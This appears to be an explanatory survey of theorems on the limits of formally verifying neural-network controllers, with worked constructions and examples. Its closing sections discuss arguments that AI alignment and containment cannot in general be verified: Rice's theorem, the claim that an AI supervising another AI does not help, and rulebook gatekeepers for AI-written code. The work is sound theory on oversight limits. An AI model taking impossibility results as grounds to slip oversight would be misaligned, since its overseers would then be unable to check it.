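# Limits of formal verification for learned continuous-time controllers

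## What a learned continuous-time controller is, and what it means to certify one

A controller is a device or program that reads measurements of a physical system and sends back commands, such as a thermostat, an autopilot or an insulin pump. Control engineers call this system the plant and describe it by a differential equation, because temperatures, positions and speeds change continuously. In a learned controller, the rule that turns measurements into commands is a neural network, whose numerical weights come from training. Such networks can handle inputs, such as camera images, for which nobody knows how to write a good rule by hand. But training gives no assurance about situations it did not cover, and testing covers only the situations that someone thought to try. Formal verification is the attempt to prove, from the weights and the plant's equation, that the system never enters a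 dangerous state. Computer scientists and control theorists disagree about how far an algorithm can do this in general, partly over theorems and partly over which mathematical model of a controller the theorems should describe.

Most of the theory deals with ReLU networks. Each unit forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant to get z, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The whole network then computes a continuous, piecewise-affine function, meaning that its input space divides into finitely many flat-sided regions, and on each region the output is a linear function plus a constant. This simple structure does little to help a person understand what a particular network computes. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network with three hidden units and weights of 0, 1 and −1 that computes the larger of its two inputs. With weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13, the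 same layout computes a function with no evident description.

### The closed loop in four set-ups

Write x for the state of the plant (a list of numbers), u for the command, and x' for the rate at which the state changes. The plant is an equation x' = f(x, u). Connecting a network π that reads the state and issues the command u = π(x) gives the closed loop

x' = f(x, π(x)).

An aircraft taxiing down a runway is a typical case. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) describes the aircraft's state by two numbers, the sideways distance p from the centre line and the heading error θ. At 5 metres per second, with 5 metres between the front and back wheels, the plant is p' = 5 sin θ and θ' = tan φ, where φ is the steering angle. A network estimates p and θ from a wing camera's images, and a fixed formula turns the estimates into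 φ. A second network replaces the camera, generating the image it would capture in a given state, so that φ can be calculated from the state. The main safety requirement is that the aircraft stays on the runway.

The equation x' = f(x, π(x)) assumes **continuous actuation**, in which the network reads the state and adjusts the command at every instant. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues treat this as the limit of a controller that runs at an ever higher frequency. No digital computer reaches that limit, but the model is mathematically well behaved. A ReLU network is always Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes by at most a constant times the change in its input. If f is also Lipschitz, each starting state has exactly one trajectory, which continues for all time.

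A controller may also have a memory that evolves continuously. In that case it is a **neural ODE**, a differential equation whose right-hand side is a neural network; Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, write the basic form as z' = g(z), with g a network. When such a system serves as a controller, its internal state z responds to the plant and the plant responds to z:

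x' = f(x, k(z)),  z' = g(z, x),

where k reads a command off the internal state. Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2026), in *TNODEV*, count the control of safety-critical machines among the uses in which neural ODEs have begun to appear. The memory makes a real difference to the analysis. The same plant state can now draw different commands, depending on what happened earlier, and a verifier has to follow x and z together, in a space with as many extra dimensions as the designer gave the memory.

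Most real controllers work in rounds. Under a **zero-order hold**, the controller reads the state every h seconds and holds its output constant in between, so u(t) = π(x(kh)) for kh ≤ t < (k+1)h, while the plant keeps moving continuously. The states at the reading times form a sequence in which each determines the next, x₍k+1₎ = F(x₍k₎), and much of the theory is about such sequences. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024), for example, considers only the plant's output at each round, not its intermediate states. A proof of safety for the sequence alone therefore does not rule out a dangerous excursion between two readings.

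Finally, there is the **discretised implementation**, the controller as it runs on a computer. It operates in time steps and with finite-precision numbers, while the plant in the closed loop remains continuous. The sensor rounds the state before the network reads it, the processor stores the weights to a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, and the actuator accepts only certain command values. *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants* (2017) addresses this set-up, where guarantees must cover both the time steps and the rounding. Its controllers come from program synthesis, the automatic construction of a program from a specification, rather than from training.

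A theorem about one of these set-ups may not hold for another. Much of the argument over the limits of verification is about whether a result for exact real numbers or discrete rounds also applies to the system someone wants to certify.

### Safety, time horizons and verdicts

A safety property specifies an initial set, containing every state in which the system might start, and an unsafe set, containing the states it must avoid. The closed loop is safe if no trajectory from the initial set ever enters the unsafe set. The reachability problem is to decide whether some trajectory from the initial set enters a given target set, so the closed loop is safe exactly when the unsafe set is not reachable from the initial set.

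An algorithm can work on such a question only if the question has a finite description. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) uses a common convention in which the weights are rational numbers and linear inequalities with rational coefficients define the initial and target sets. Boxes and other flat-sided regions can be described this way. In continuous time, the algorithm also needs a formula for f.

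A bounded-horizon property concerns trajectories up to some finite time, while an unbounded one concerns all t ≥ 0. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which verifies networks in feedback with nonlinear plants, includes the bound in its definition of the system. That definition specifies a step length δ, a number of steps T and a set of unsafe states for each step, so the total horizon is T·δ. Some tools check even less than a bounded horizon. The verifier of Sayed and colleagues evaluates its property only at a single final time, so a trajectory that enters a forbidden region and leaves before then would satisfy the specification. Checking safety in the sense above requires the reachable tube, which is the set of all states the system can visit at any moment up to the end of the horizon.

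A verifier is sound if it never certifies an unsafe system, and complete if it certifies every safe one. Neither property is enough on its own, because a program that always prints "unknown" is sound and one that always prints "safe" is complete.

Practical tools usually achieve soundness by computing a set that is certain to contain every reachable state and probably contains others. If this enclosure does not overlap the unsafe set, the system is safe. If it does, the system may be able to reach an unsafe state, or the enclosure may only be too loose, and the tool cannot distinguish the two cases. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues call the computed set itself "sound" if it leaves out no reachable output and "complete" if it also includes no unreachable output. The two usages are compatible, but "complete" does not always mean the same thing from one paper to the next.

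### Decidability, the halting problem and reductions

A problem is decidable if some algorithm answers every instance correctly in finite time. It is semi-decidable if some algorithm confirms every yes-instance in finite time but may run forever on instances whose answer is no.

The standard example of a problem that is semi-decidable but not decidable is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. It is semi-decidable because one can confirm a yes by running the program until it stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that it is not decidable. Suppose an algorithm H always gave the right answer. Then one could write a program D that takes a program's text and uses H to determine whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When D is run on its own text,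 it therefore stops exactly when H's answer is that it doesn't. This contradicts the assumption that H is always right, so no such H exists.

Most undecidability proofs for control systems use a reduction from the halting problem. The proof gives an algorithm that converts any program M into a closed loop S(M), with an initial set and an unsafe set, such that M halts exactly when S(M) reaches the unsafe set. An algorithm that decided reachability for all such systems would therefore also decide whether any program halts. No algorithm can do that, so reachability is undecidable for that class of systems.

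The reduction rules out only an algorithm that answers correctly for every problem in an infinite family. It does not prevent an engineer from finding and proving the yes-or-no answer for one particular aircraft with one particular network. The result also covers only the class of systems that contains the translated programs. It extends to any larger class, because an algorithm for the larger class would also handle the smaller one, but it does not establish undecidability for a narrower class. If the translation produces systems that run in discrete rounds, or that store a whole program's memory in the digits of one real number, then systems without those features may still be decidable.

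Decidable problems can be out of reach in practice, and complexity theory sorts them by the time or memory they need as the description of the instance grows. Three classes recur in this field:

- NP contains the problems whose yes-answers have a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though perhaps in exponential time.
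- NEXP is the counterpart of NP with exponential time allowed for the check.

Each class includes the one before it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it efficiently, which makes it as hard as any problem in the class.

Even for a single pass through a ReLU network, it is NP-complete to determine whether some input from one flat-sided region produces an output in another, as Katz and colleagues showed and Schilling and Zimmermann recount. A certificate can be a list stating whether each unit is on or off. Once those states are known, the network is an affine function and the question becomes a system of linear inequalities, which computers solve quickly. The problem is hard because there are up to 2ⁿ possible lists for n units.

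Repeating the pass makes verification harder, by an amount that depends on the time bound. Bournez and colleagues prove this for ReLU networks only four units wide that receive their own output as the next input. Reachability within T rounds is NP-complete if T is written in unary, as a row of T marks, and NEXP-complete if T is written in binary, where 20 digits suffice for a million rounds. With no bound on the number of rounds, reachability is undecidable.

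### Finding danger and proving safety

Safety is the negation of reachability, since a system is safe exactly when no trajectory from an allowed starting state reaches the unsafe set. It is easier to confirm that a system is unsafe than that it is safe, because an unsafe system has a finite witness: a starting state and a time at which the trajectory from that state is in the unsafe set. A computer can search for a witness by simulating more and more starting states over longer and longer times, and anyone who doubts the result can rerun the simulation.

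The search works only under some conditions. With a single starting state and discrete rounds it is trivial, since one only has to run the system. A whole region contains infinitely many starting states, and Schilling and Zimmermann point out that plain enumeration is then no longer an algorithm. They recover semi-decidability for plants that a certain kind of automaton can describe, one that reads real numbers as infinite strings of digits. In continuous time, the computer has to simulate with guaranteed error bounds. The search succeeds if the unsafe trajectory enters the interior of the unsafe set and the initial set also contains the starting states close to the trajectory's own. If the trajectory only touches the edge of the unsafe set, the search may never confirm it, because no finite precision settles whether it touched. Blanc (2026), in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation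 of Robust Dynamical Systems*, describes reachability for general dynamical systems as computably enumerable (another term for semi-decidable) but not decidable.

Safety over unlimited time has no witness of this sort. However long a simulation runs without incident, a disaster could still follow, and an enclosure of the reachable states up to some finite time T has the same limit. No cleverer search can overcome this limit in general. If a class of systems had semi-decision procedures for both danger and safety, running the two side by side would always produce an answer, and reachability would be decidable. So wherever reachability is semi-decidable but undecidable, safety cannot be semi-decidable. It follows that for any sound, machine-checkable proof system, some safe member of the class has no proof of safety in that system, since otherwise a search through all proofs would semi-decide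 safety.

An argument that covers all times at once can settle an individual case, usually by exhibiting a region that contains the initial set, avoids the unsafe set, and has a boundary that no trajectory crosses outward. Such an argument is finite, and a machine can often check it. But a person or program must first find it, and no method of finding it works every time.

The output of working tools is lopsided in the same way. The verifier of Sayed and colleagues returns one of three verdicts. It first simulates trajectories from the corners, the centre and some random points of the initial set, and reports FALSIFIED if any of them violates the property. Otherwise it computes an enclosure, splits the initial set wherever the enclosure is too loose to decide, and tries again on the pieces. It reports SAFE when every piece passes and UNKNOWN when it runs out of time or permitted splits. Because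 the tool works up to a fixed final time, an UNKNOWN verdict results from the loose enclosure and limited budget, not from undecidability.

### A running example

A closed loop with one state variable is enough to show most of the effects at issue. The plant is

x' = x + u.

With no command (u = 0) the state grows like eᵗ, so the plant runs away from zero by itself. The controller pushes back with limited strength:

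u = −clip(2x), where clip(z) = ReLU(z+1) − ReLU(z−1) − 1.

For z ≤ −1, both ReLU terms are zero and clip(z) = −1. Between −1 and 1, only the first term is active, and clip(z) = (z+1) − 1 = z. For z ≥ 1, both are active, and clip(z) = (z+1) − (z−1) − 1 = 1. The controller is therefore a network with one hidden layer of two ReLU units. Its weights are hand-picked, but a verifier would treat the network the same way if they had come from training, because it uses only their values.

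The unsafe set is |x| ≥ 2. The two initial sets are A, with |x| ≤ 0.8, and B, with |x| ≤ 1.

Substituting the controller into the plant gives x' = x − clip(2x), which has three regimes:

| Region | Command u | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ −1/2 | 1 | x' = x + 1 |
| −1/2 ≤ x ≤ 1/2 | −2x | x' = −x |
| x ≥ 1/2 | −1 | x' = x − 1 |

In the middle region the state decays to zero like e⁻ᵗ. On the right the command has reached its limit of −1, and the outcome depends on whether the plant's own growth, which equals x, is smaller or larger than 1. At x = 1 the two cancel and x' = 0, so a trajectory that starts there stays there. This is an equilibrium. From any other starting state x₀ ≥ 1/2 the solution is

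x(t) = 1 + (x₀ − 1)eᵗ

for as long as the state remains in the right-hand region. The distance from 1 grows exponentially, which is what makes the equilibrium unstable. A start below 1 moves down, reaches 1/2 at time ln(0.5/(1 − x₀)), and then decays towards zero. From 0.8 this first stage takes ln 2.5, or about 0.92 time units. A start above 1 moves up and enters the unsafe set at time ln(1/(x₀ − 1)), which for x₀ = 1.001 is about 6.9. The left side is the mirror image, with an unstable equilibrium at x = −1. The third equilibrium, at zero, is stable.

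Both initial sets are therefore safe for unlimited time under continuous actuation. Trajectories from both sets shrink towards zero, except the two in set B that start at exactly 1 and −1 and stay there. None of them can leave the interval from −1 to 1, because it would have to meet the constant trajectory at 1 or −1, and two different trajectories of a Lipschitz equation never meet. Set B is also the largest safe initial set, since every trajectory that starts with |x₀| > 1 ends in the unsafe set.

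### Four views of what can be certified

**No general procedure can decide reachability.** A network that controls a plant repeatedly acts on the results of its own earlier commands, so the loop behaves like a recurrent network, which can execute a program. Schilling and Zimmermann conclude that reachability is "undecidable even for trivial plants and fixed-depth neural networks". In their construction, the plant's next state is the network's command. Simplifying the plant therefore doesn't make the problem decidable, and according to Bournez and colleagues, neither does narrowing the network. Both theorems are about discrete time steps.

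**One view is that undecidability disappears once small disturbances are allowed**, because the constructions above rely on exactness that no physical system has. Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026), in *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, report that researchers often attribute the hardness to "excessive precision that does not reflect physical reality". The proposed remedy is to ask only for properties that survive some non-zero disturbance, or to accept answers that are correct up to a small error δ. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) proves that bounded reachability becomes decidable with such a tolerance for a broad class of systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches. But whether undecidability disappears depends on how disturbance is defined. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) records positive results under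 some definitions, and a theorem by Henzinger and Raskin that the main undecidability results survive under another.

A proof only has to cover one particular controller, so an engineer who is free to retrain can discard networks that are hard to certify. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) trains a controller together with a function that should decrease along every trajectory, then uses a solver to check that it does. If the check succeeds, trajectories that start in a certain region stay there for all t ≥ 0. If it fails, training resumes. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study in automated drug dosing, explains why certificates of this kind, including barrier certificates, are preferable to step-by-step enclosures: approximation errors build up from step to step and limit the enclosures to finite horizons. However, *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers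 Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2026) notes that exact checks are difficult to scale to large state spaces and deeper networks.

**The digital implementation must be verified.** A deployed controller is a program with a clock and a fixed number of bits, and a proof about an ideal controller leaves out the errors that the program introduces. *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants* treats the program itself as the natural object of analysis, because program semantics capture finite-precision arithmetic exactly. Real systems also run neither continuously nor at a strictly fixed frequency, because small timing errors make the period fluctuate. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues concede this, although their own method assumes continuous actuation.

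## The view that no general procedure can exist

The proofs behind this view are all reductions from the halting problem, and the view is strong because the proofs apply even to some very simple classes of systems. Since the 1990s, researchers have removed complicated physics, wide networks, fractional weights and uncertain starting states from the systems they study, and reachability has remained undecidable.

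### Hybrid automata

A hybrid automaton is a finite-state machine in which each mode has a differential equation for some real-valued variables. A simple example is a thermostat with the modes "on" and "off" and one variable for the temperature. The variables evolve while the automaton stays in a mode. When they satisfy a condition called a guard, the automaton may jump to another mode, and the jump can reset some of the variables.

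In *What's decidable about hybrid automata?* (1998, the journal version of a 1995 paper), Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues located a boundary between decidable and undecidable reachability within the rectangular automata, a class of hybrid automata. In a rectangular automaton, each mode sets constant lower and upper bounds on every variable's rate of change, and guards compare variables only with constants. The automaton is initialized if it resets a variable whenever a jump changes the bounds on that variable's rate. Reachability is decidable for initialized rectangular automata, and the paper gives an algorithm that needs only polynomial memory, which is the best possible. Without the reset rule, reachability is undecidable, and according to *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations*, this holds even with only five clocks (variables that always grow at rate 1) and one variable that switches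 between two rates.

A small calculation shows why the reset rule matters so much. Suppose a clock c has a value d between 0 and 1/2, and the automaton resets c to zero each time it reaches 1. One time unit later, c equals d again, having been reset exactly d time units earlier. Let a second variable z start from zero when c is reset and grow at rate 2, so that it equals 2d at the end of the time unit. If the automaton then switches z to rate 1 without resetting it, z becomes an ordinary clock with twice the original value of c.

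Doubling is enough for arithmetic on whole numbers. If a clock stores the number n as 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, doubling the clock's value subtracts one from n. To add one, the automaton guesses a new value and checks that its double equals the old one. An initialized automaton cannot do this, because it would have to reset z at the switch and lose the doubled value. Keeping z at rate 2 permanently does not help either, because z is then only a clock that counts in half units.

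In the lecture slides *Reachability analysis*, Mitra describes the 1995 proof as a reduction from the halting problem for two-counter machines and concludes that safety properties cannot be verified automatically for the class. Henzinger and Raskin (2000) consider rectangular reachability the undecidable problem that best shows the field's essential limits.

Reachability can be undecidable even without resets. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* also reports a theorem by Asarin, Maler and Pnueli about systems in which space is divided into regions and the state moves through each region at a fixed velocity. In the plane, reachability is decidable for these systems, and the proof relies on how curves divide a plane. In three dimensions, they can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, so reachability is undecidable.

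A learned controller resembles these systems in some ways. A ReLU network is affine on each of finitely many regions, so if the plant is affine too, the closed loop is a hybrid automaton with one mode for each region. The running example x' = x − clip(2x) has three modes. But the undecidable automata can reset a variable instantly or change direction abruptly at the border between regions of fixed velocity. Under continuous actuation, such a closed loop can do neither, because its right-hand side is a continuous function of the state. The hybrid-automata theorems therefore show that a system needs few capabilities to compute, but they leave open whether a neural controller has those capabilities.

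### From recurrent networks to controllers

The argument has included neural networks since 1991, when Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent networks, which receive their own output as part of their next input, can simulate Turing machines. Their units computed a ramp, which Schilling and Zimmermann describe as in effect a ReLU cut off at 1, and the network stored the machine's tape in the digits of real numbers. In 1996 Heikki Hyötyniemi constructed a network of ordinary ReLU units that simulates a two-counter machine instead.

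Schilling and Zimmermann extended this to control, where feedback through the plant makes even a memoryless network recurrent. They say their construction is mainly of pedagogical value because it is close to Hyötyniemi's. It is worth following in full because it shows exactly the problem a verifier would have to solve.

A two-counter machine is a program with almost no instructions. Its memory consists of two counters, c₀ and c₁, each holding a natural number of any size, and a program counter pc, which holds the number of the current line. The lines run from 0 to k−1, and the last one is STOP. Every other line contains one of three instructions:

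- INC(i) adds one to counter i and moves to the next line.
- DEC(i) subtracts one from counter i, unless it is already zero, and moves to the next line.
- JZ(i, m) jumps to line m if counter i is zero, and otherwise moves to the next line.

The machine starts at line 0 with both counters at zero. Marvin Minsky's 1967 textbook on computation is the standard source for the theorem that no algorithm can determine, for every program for such a machine, whether it reaches STOP.

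Three numbers (pc, c₀, c₁) describe everything about the machine at a given moment. Schilling and Zimmermann build a ReLU network with three inputs and three outputs that turns each such triple into the next one. The network first has to find out which line is current. For each line ℓ, a small group of units (a gadget) computes a number a that is 1 if pc = ℓ and 0 for any other whole number. One formula with these values is

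a = ReLU(1 − ReLU(pc − ℓ) − ReLU(ℓ − pc)).

If pc equals ℓ, both inner terms are zero and a = 1. If pc differs from ℓ by one or more, the inner terms add up to at least 1 and a = 0.

Each line also has an instruction gadget, which uses a as a switch. With a = 1 it carries out the instruction, and with a = 0 it copies its input unchanged. For INC(0), adding a to both pc and c₀ is enough. For DEC(0), the gadget adds a to pc and replaces c₀ by ReLU(c₀ − a), which cannot fall below zero. The jump needs one more unit. For JZ(1, m), the number b = ReLU(a − c₁) is 1 only if this line is current and c₁ is zero. The new program counter is then

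pc + a + (m − ℓ − 1)·b.

If c₁ is positive, then b = 0 and the program counter increases by one. If c₁ is zero, then b = 1 and the sum is m.

All k−1 instruction gadgets run in parallel in every round, and the network adds their outputs. All but the current one return a copy of the input, so the output layer subtracts the k−2 extra copies from the sum.

The example program has five lines: INC(0), INC(0), JZ(1, 4), DEC(0) and STOP. After one round it is in the state (1, 1, 0), meaning line 1 is current, c₀ is 1 and c₁ is 0. The table traces the next two rounds, in which the network executes the INC on line 1 and then the JZ on line 2.

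| Gadget | Output for the input (1, 1, 0) | Output for the input (2, 2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Line 0: INC(0) | (1, 1, 0) | (2, 2, 0) |
| Line 1: INC(0) | (2, 2, 0) | (2, 2, 0) |
| Line 2: JZ(1, 4) | (1, 1, 0) | (4, 2, 0) |
| Line 3: DEC(0) | (1, 1, 0) | (2, 2, 0) |
| Sum | (5, 5, 0) | (10, 8, 0) |
| Sum minus three copies of the input | (2, 2, 0) | (4, 2, 0) |

In the second of these rounds, c₁ is zero, so b = 1 and the new program counter is 2 + 1 + (4 − 2 − 1) = 4, which means the machine has reached STOP. From then on, every a is zero, each gadget copies its input, and the state stays at (4, 2, 0).

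Schilling and Zimmermann define the plant as P(x, u) = u, so the next state is the network's command. The initial set contains only the point (0, 0, 0), and the target set contains the states in which pc is the number of the STOP line. The closed loop reaches the target exactly when the program halts. If the third line of the example is changed to JZ(1, 0), the program loops through lines 0, 1 and 2 forever and the target becomes unreachable. In the network, this change alters one weight, m − ℓ − 1, from 1 to −3. The effect is easy to see in a five-line program, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether the target is reachable.

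### How much can be taken away

Reachability was already known to be undecidable for sufficiently complicated plants with no controller. It remains undecidable for a network controlling the trivial plant, so simple physics does not make the problem tractable. The network is also modest, with whole-number weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, although the width of the layers grows with the length of the program. There is a single starting state, and the target condition is just that one output equals a fixed number.

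Depth is not essential either. In a second version, Schilling and Zimmermann place the hidden layers side by side as separate tracks within one wide layer. In each round, every track computes its own layer and passes the result to the next track, so seven rounds of the shallow network compute what the deep one computes in one round. The extra rounds produce unfinished results, which might satisfy the target condition by accident. To prevent this, they add seven state variables through which a 1 circulates, and the target condition requires the 1 to be back at its starting place. The drawback is that the number of inputs and outputs now grows with the program.

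P(x, u) = u is a linear plant, so any tool that claims to decide reachability over unlimited time for all discrete-time linear plants with ReLU controllers would have to handle it. An engineer may object, with some reason, that it is not really a plant, because it only stores the last command and nobody needs to certify such a system. The theorem does not cover plants whose state must stay within bounds, as temperatures and steering angles do, because the counters in the construction can grow without limit and a network cannot count upwards forever on a bounded region.

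### A computer in a bounded cube

Bournez and colleagues remove that restriction. The state of their system is four numbers between 0 and 1, whose digits store the unlimited memory of a Turing machine. The network has only four units in each hidden layer.

The obvious encoding would read the tape as the binary digits of a number. This fails for two reasons. Two different tapes can give the same number, because 0.0111… and 0.1000… are equal in binary. Moreover, the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at the value 1/2, and a ReLU network, being continuous, cannot jump. Bournez and colleagues therefore use base 4, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1, a device that goes back to Siegelmann and Sontag. A number whose first digit is 1 now lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and a number whose first digit is 3 lies between 3/4 and 1. The network can change its answer gradually in the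 gap between the two intervals, where no valid tape lies. The function

lead(x) = 1 + 8·ReLU(x − 1/2) − 8·ReLU(x − 3/4)

gives the first digit of every valid encoding, and 4x − lead(x) removes that digit and moves the others up.

The tape 0, 1, 1, for example, becomes 0.133 in base 4, which is 1/4 + 3/16 + 3/64 = 31/64. This is below 1/2, so lead gives 1, and removing that digit leaves 4 · 31/64 − 1 = 15/16, or 0.33 in base 4. At 15/16, lead gives 1 + 3.5 − 1.5 = 3, the next digit. To write a digit at the front, the network adds it to x and divides the sum by 4. The first coordinate holds the tape to the left of the head, and the second holds the machine's internal state followed by the rest of the tape. To move the head, the network takes a digit off one number and puts it on the front of the other. The third coordinate is working space.

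So far the simulation works only from valid encodings. These are separate points with total length zero, because almost every number between 0 and 1 has a 0 or a 2 somewhere in its base-4 expansion. Verification problems usually concern a box of starting states, such as every position within half a metre of the centre line, and almost every point in the box encodes nothing. The network still computes something from such a point, and the state could enter the target set for reasons unrelated to the Turing machine. The closed loop could then be unsafe even though the machine never halts, and the reduction would fail.

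Bournez and colleagues prove that no network can serve as a first layer that moves every starting state to a nearby valid encoding. A box is connected, meaning that an unbroken path inside it joins any two of its points. A continuous function maps this path to another unbroken path. But the valid encodings have gaps between them at every scale, so no unbroken path through valid encodings joins two different ones. Any continuous function from the box to the valid encodings must therefore send the whole box to a single point.

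They detect bad inputs instead of repairing them. The fourth coordinate starts at zero and serves as a flag. Before each simulated step, a gadget checks the first digit of each stretch of tape and the part of the second coordinate that encodes the machine's internal state. The gadget outputs zero if all of these are valid and a positive number otherwise. The flag keeps the largest output so far, so once it is positive, it can never return to zero. The target set contains only states whose flag is exactly zero.

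If the first coordinate of the starting point is 1/3, which is 0.111… in base 4, every digit is valid and the flag never moves. If it is 1/8, or 0.02 in base 4, the first digit is 0, so the gadget outputs 1/2, the flag rises to 1/2 in the first round, and the trajectory can never count as reaching the target. A finite network cannot check infinitely many digits at once, but it can check them one at a time because the simulation brings each digit to the front before reading it.

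### The ladder of time bounds

The same construction gives the results for all three kinds of time bound (NP-complete in unary, NEXP-complete in binary, undecidable with none), and only the question about Turing machines changes. For a bound of T rounds in unary, the question is whether the machine accepts some input within T steps, which is the standard NP-complete problem. The reachability problem is itself in NP because, if the target is reachable within the limit, it is reachable from some starting state with a short description, and a computer can check that state by running the loop. If T is in binary, the number of rounds can be exponential in the length of the problem's description, which gives the machine time to read an exponentially long input. With no bound, the question is whether the machine ever halts when started on an empty tape.

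The flag matters most in the two bounded cases, where the problem covers a whole box of inputs. In the undecidable case, Bournez and colleagues use a single starting point that is already a valid encoding.

The problem is undecidable even for a single fixed network. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can run any other machine if its program is on the tape. Applying the construction to a universal machine gives one network, four units wide, and only the starting point varies from problem to problem. No algorithm can decide for every starting point whether this system will enter the target set. Bournez and colleagues also prove that, with no time bound, it is undecidable even to estimate the network's worst-case output to within any fixed error smaller than 1/4.

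Both network constructions run in discrete rounds and calculate with exact real numbers, and both features matter for real controllers. Schilling and Zimmermann's construction needs whole numbers of any size, and the one by Bournez and colleagues needs numbers with arbitrarily many digits. Rounding would quickly ruin the second construction, because each shift of the tape multiplies a coordinate by 4, so an error of ε grows to about 4ᵏε after k shifts. An ordinary 64-bit floating-point number has 53 binary digits of precision, and each tape cell uses two, which leaves room for about 26 cells. Because of the same growth, an approximate version of the construction would need a larger network for every longer time horizon, so it could not prove undecidability.

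The networks are also unlike most networks an engineer would deploy. They were built by hand to amplify small differences, whereas a good controller usually shrinks differences between trajectories. Bournez and colleagues believe that the two harder cases disappear for networks that never increase the distance between two inputs, but they have not proved it. Their results do carry over to neural ODEs after discretisation, and at width 6 bounded verification remains NP-complete for smooth activation functions, even with a tolerance on the output.

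### Rice's theorem and the safety of AI in general

Some authors draw a much broader conclusion, that the safety of advanced AI cannot be verified. Their main tool is Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. To prove it, consider a program that runs for ever and never outputs anything. If this silent program has the property, some program q lacks it, and if the silent program lacks the property, some program q has it. Given any machine M, write a new program that first runs M silently and then, if M halts, behaves like q. If M never halts, the new program behaves like the silent one. An algorithm that could decide the property could therefore decide whether M halts.

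Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, treats "aligned" as such a property and concludes that no algorithm can certify every safe general AI without error and in reasonable time. He then extends the argument to systems that rewrite their own code, and argues that no algorithm can determine in general whether a property that holds now will survive the next rewrite. In his view, having a second AI supervise the first does not help, because a supervisor able to audit a general system would be equally general and would need its own supervisor.

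Rice's theorem is about programs in a language that can express any computation, so it does not cover a ReLU network that runs once. Such a network always finishes, and questions about its output are decidable, though NP-complete. The theorem applies to controllers only when they run repeatedly without a time limit, and proving that it does required constructions like those of Schilling and Zimmermann.

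The same constructions also expose a weakness in Gumbau Mezquita's distinction between general and narrow AI. He counts narrow systems as certifiable because they stay within decidable theories such as the arithmetic of the real numbers, for which Alfred Tarski gave a decision procedure. A network that steers an aircraft along a runway looks narrow by this standard. Yet the two-counter network uses only addition, multiplication by constants and maxima of real numbers, and reachability for it is undecidable. A formula of real arithmetic can state that the loop reaches the target within 50 rounds, but it cannot in general state that the loop does so after some unspecified number of rounds, which is the question that encodes the halting problem. Whether a controller can be verified therefore depends more on the time horizon than on how general its intelligence is.

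*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) makes the general argument more precise. Pérez-Acle imagines a gatekeeper who reads each program an AI assistant writes and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper has two finite rulebooks, one for programs to allow and one for programs to refuse, and a machine must be able to check the evidence behind every verdict. Suppose the only rule is that a program must never perform a certain forbidden operation. As with closed loops, danger is then easier to confirm than safety, because a finite rulebook can cover exactly the unsafe programs but none can cover exactly the safe ones. The proof uses a program that runs some machine M and performs the forbidden operation if M halts. Pérez-Acle credits this construction to *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021).

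Pérez-Acle also shows that it is easy to construct a safe program that a given rulebook does not certify. For any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, one can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. The rulebook cannot contain such a certificate, since the program would then be unsafe. So the search never ends, and the program is safe but uncertified. This program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's certificates.

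Another example, which needs no trickery, is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and mathematicians have been unable to prove or disprove the conjecture. A two-counter machine can carry out the same search, so there is also a ReLU controller with a trivial plant whose safety is equivalent to the conjecture.

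A limit on running time makes the gatekeeper's problem decidable, but not necessarily quick to solve. If programs may run for at most T steps, the gatekeeper can run each one for T steps and watch what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. For any faster checker, one can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted.

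Such programs are rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of between 4 and 24 instructions, of which about 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Watching for only 8 steps missed 30 per cent of the unsafe programs of length 24, while watching for 128 steps missed none at any length. Random programs are a poor model of trained networks, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a learned controller would cause trouble. They do support his view that the theorem describes the worst case and not the typical one.

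### The reply from machines that halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that, by Rice's theorem, alignment is undecidable for an arbitrary AI model, but argue that developers don't have to deploy arbitrary models. A preprint of the same work, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, 2024), argued that developers can start from components proven to have the desired property and combine them only through operations that preserve it. This produces an endless list of systems, each guaranteed to have the property. The proposal also requires an architecture that ensures the system always halts, so the answer to the halting problem is known.

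The reply is logically sound, and hybrid automata provide a precedent. Reachability is undecidable for rectangular automata in general, but if an engineer designs the automaton to reset each variable when its rate changes, an algorithm can always decide reachability.

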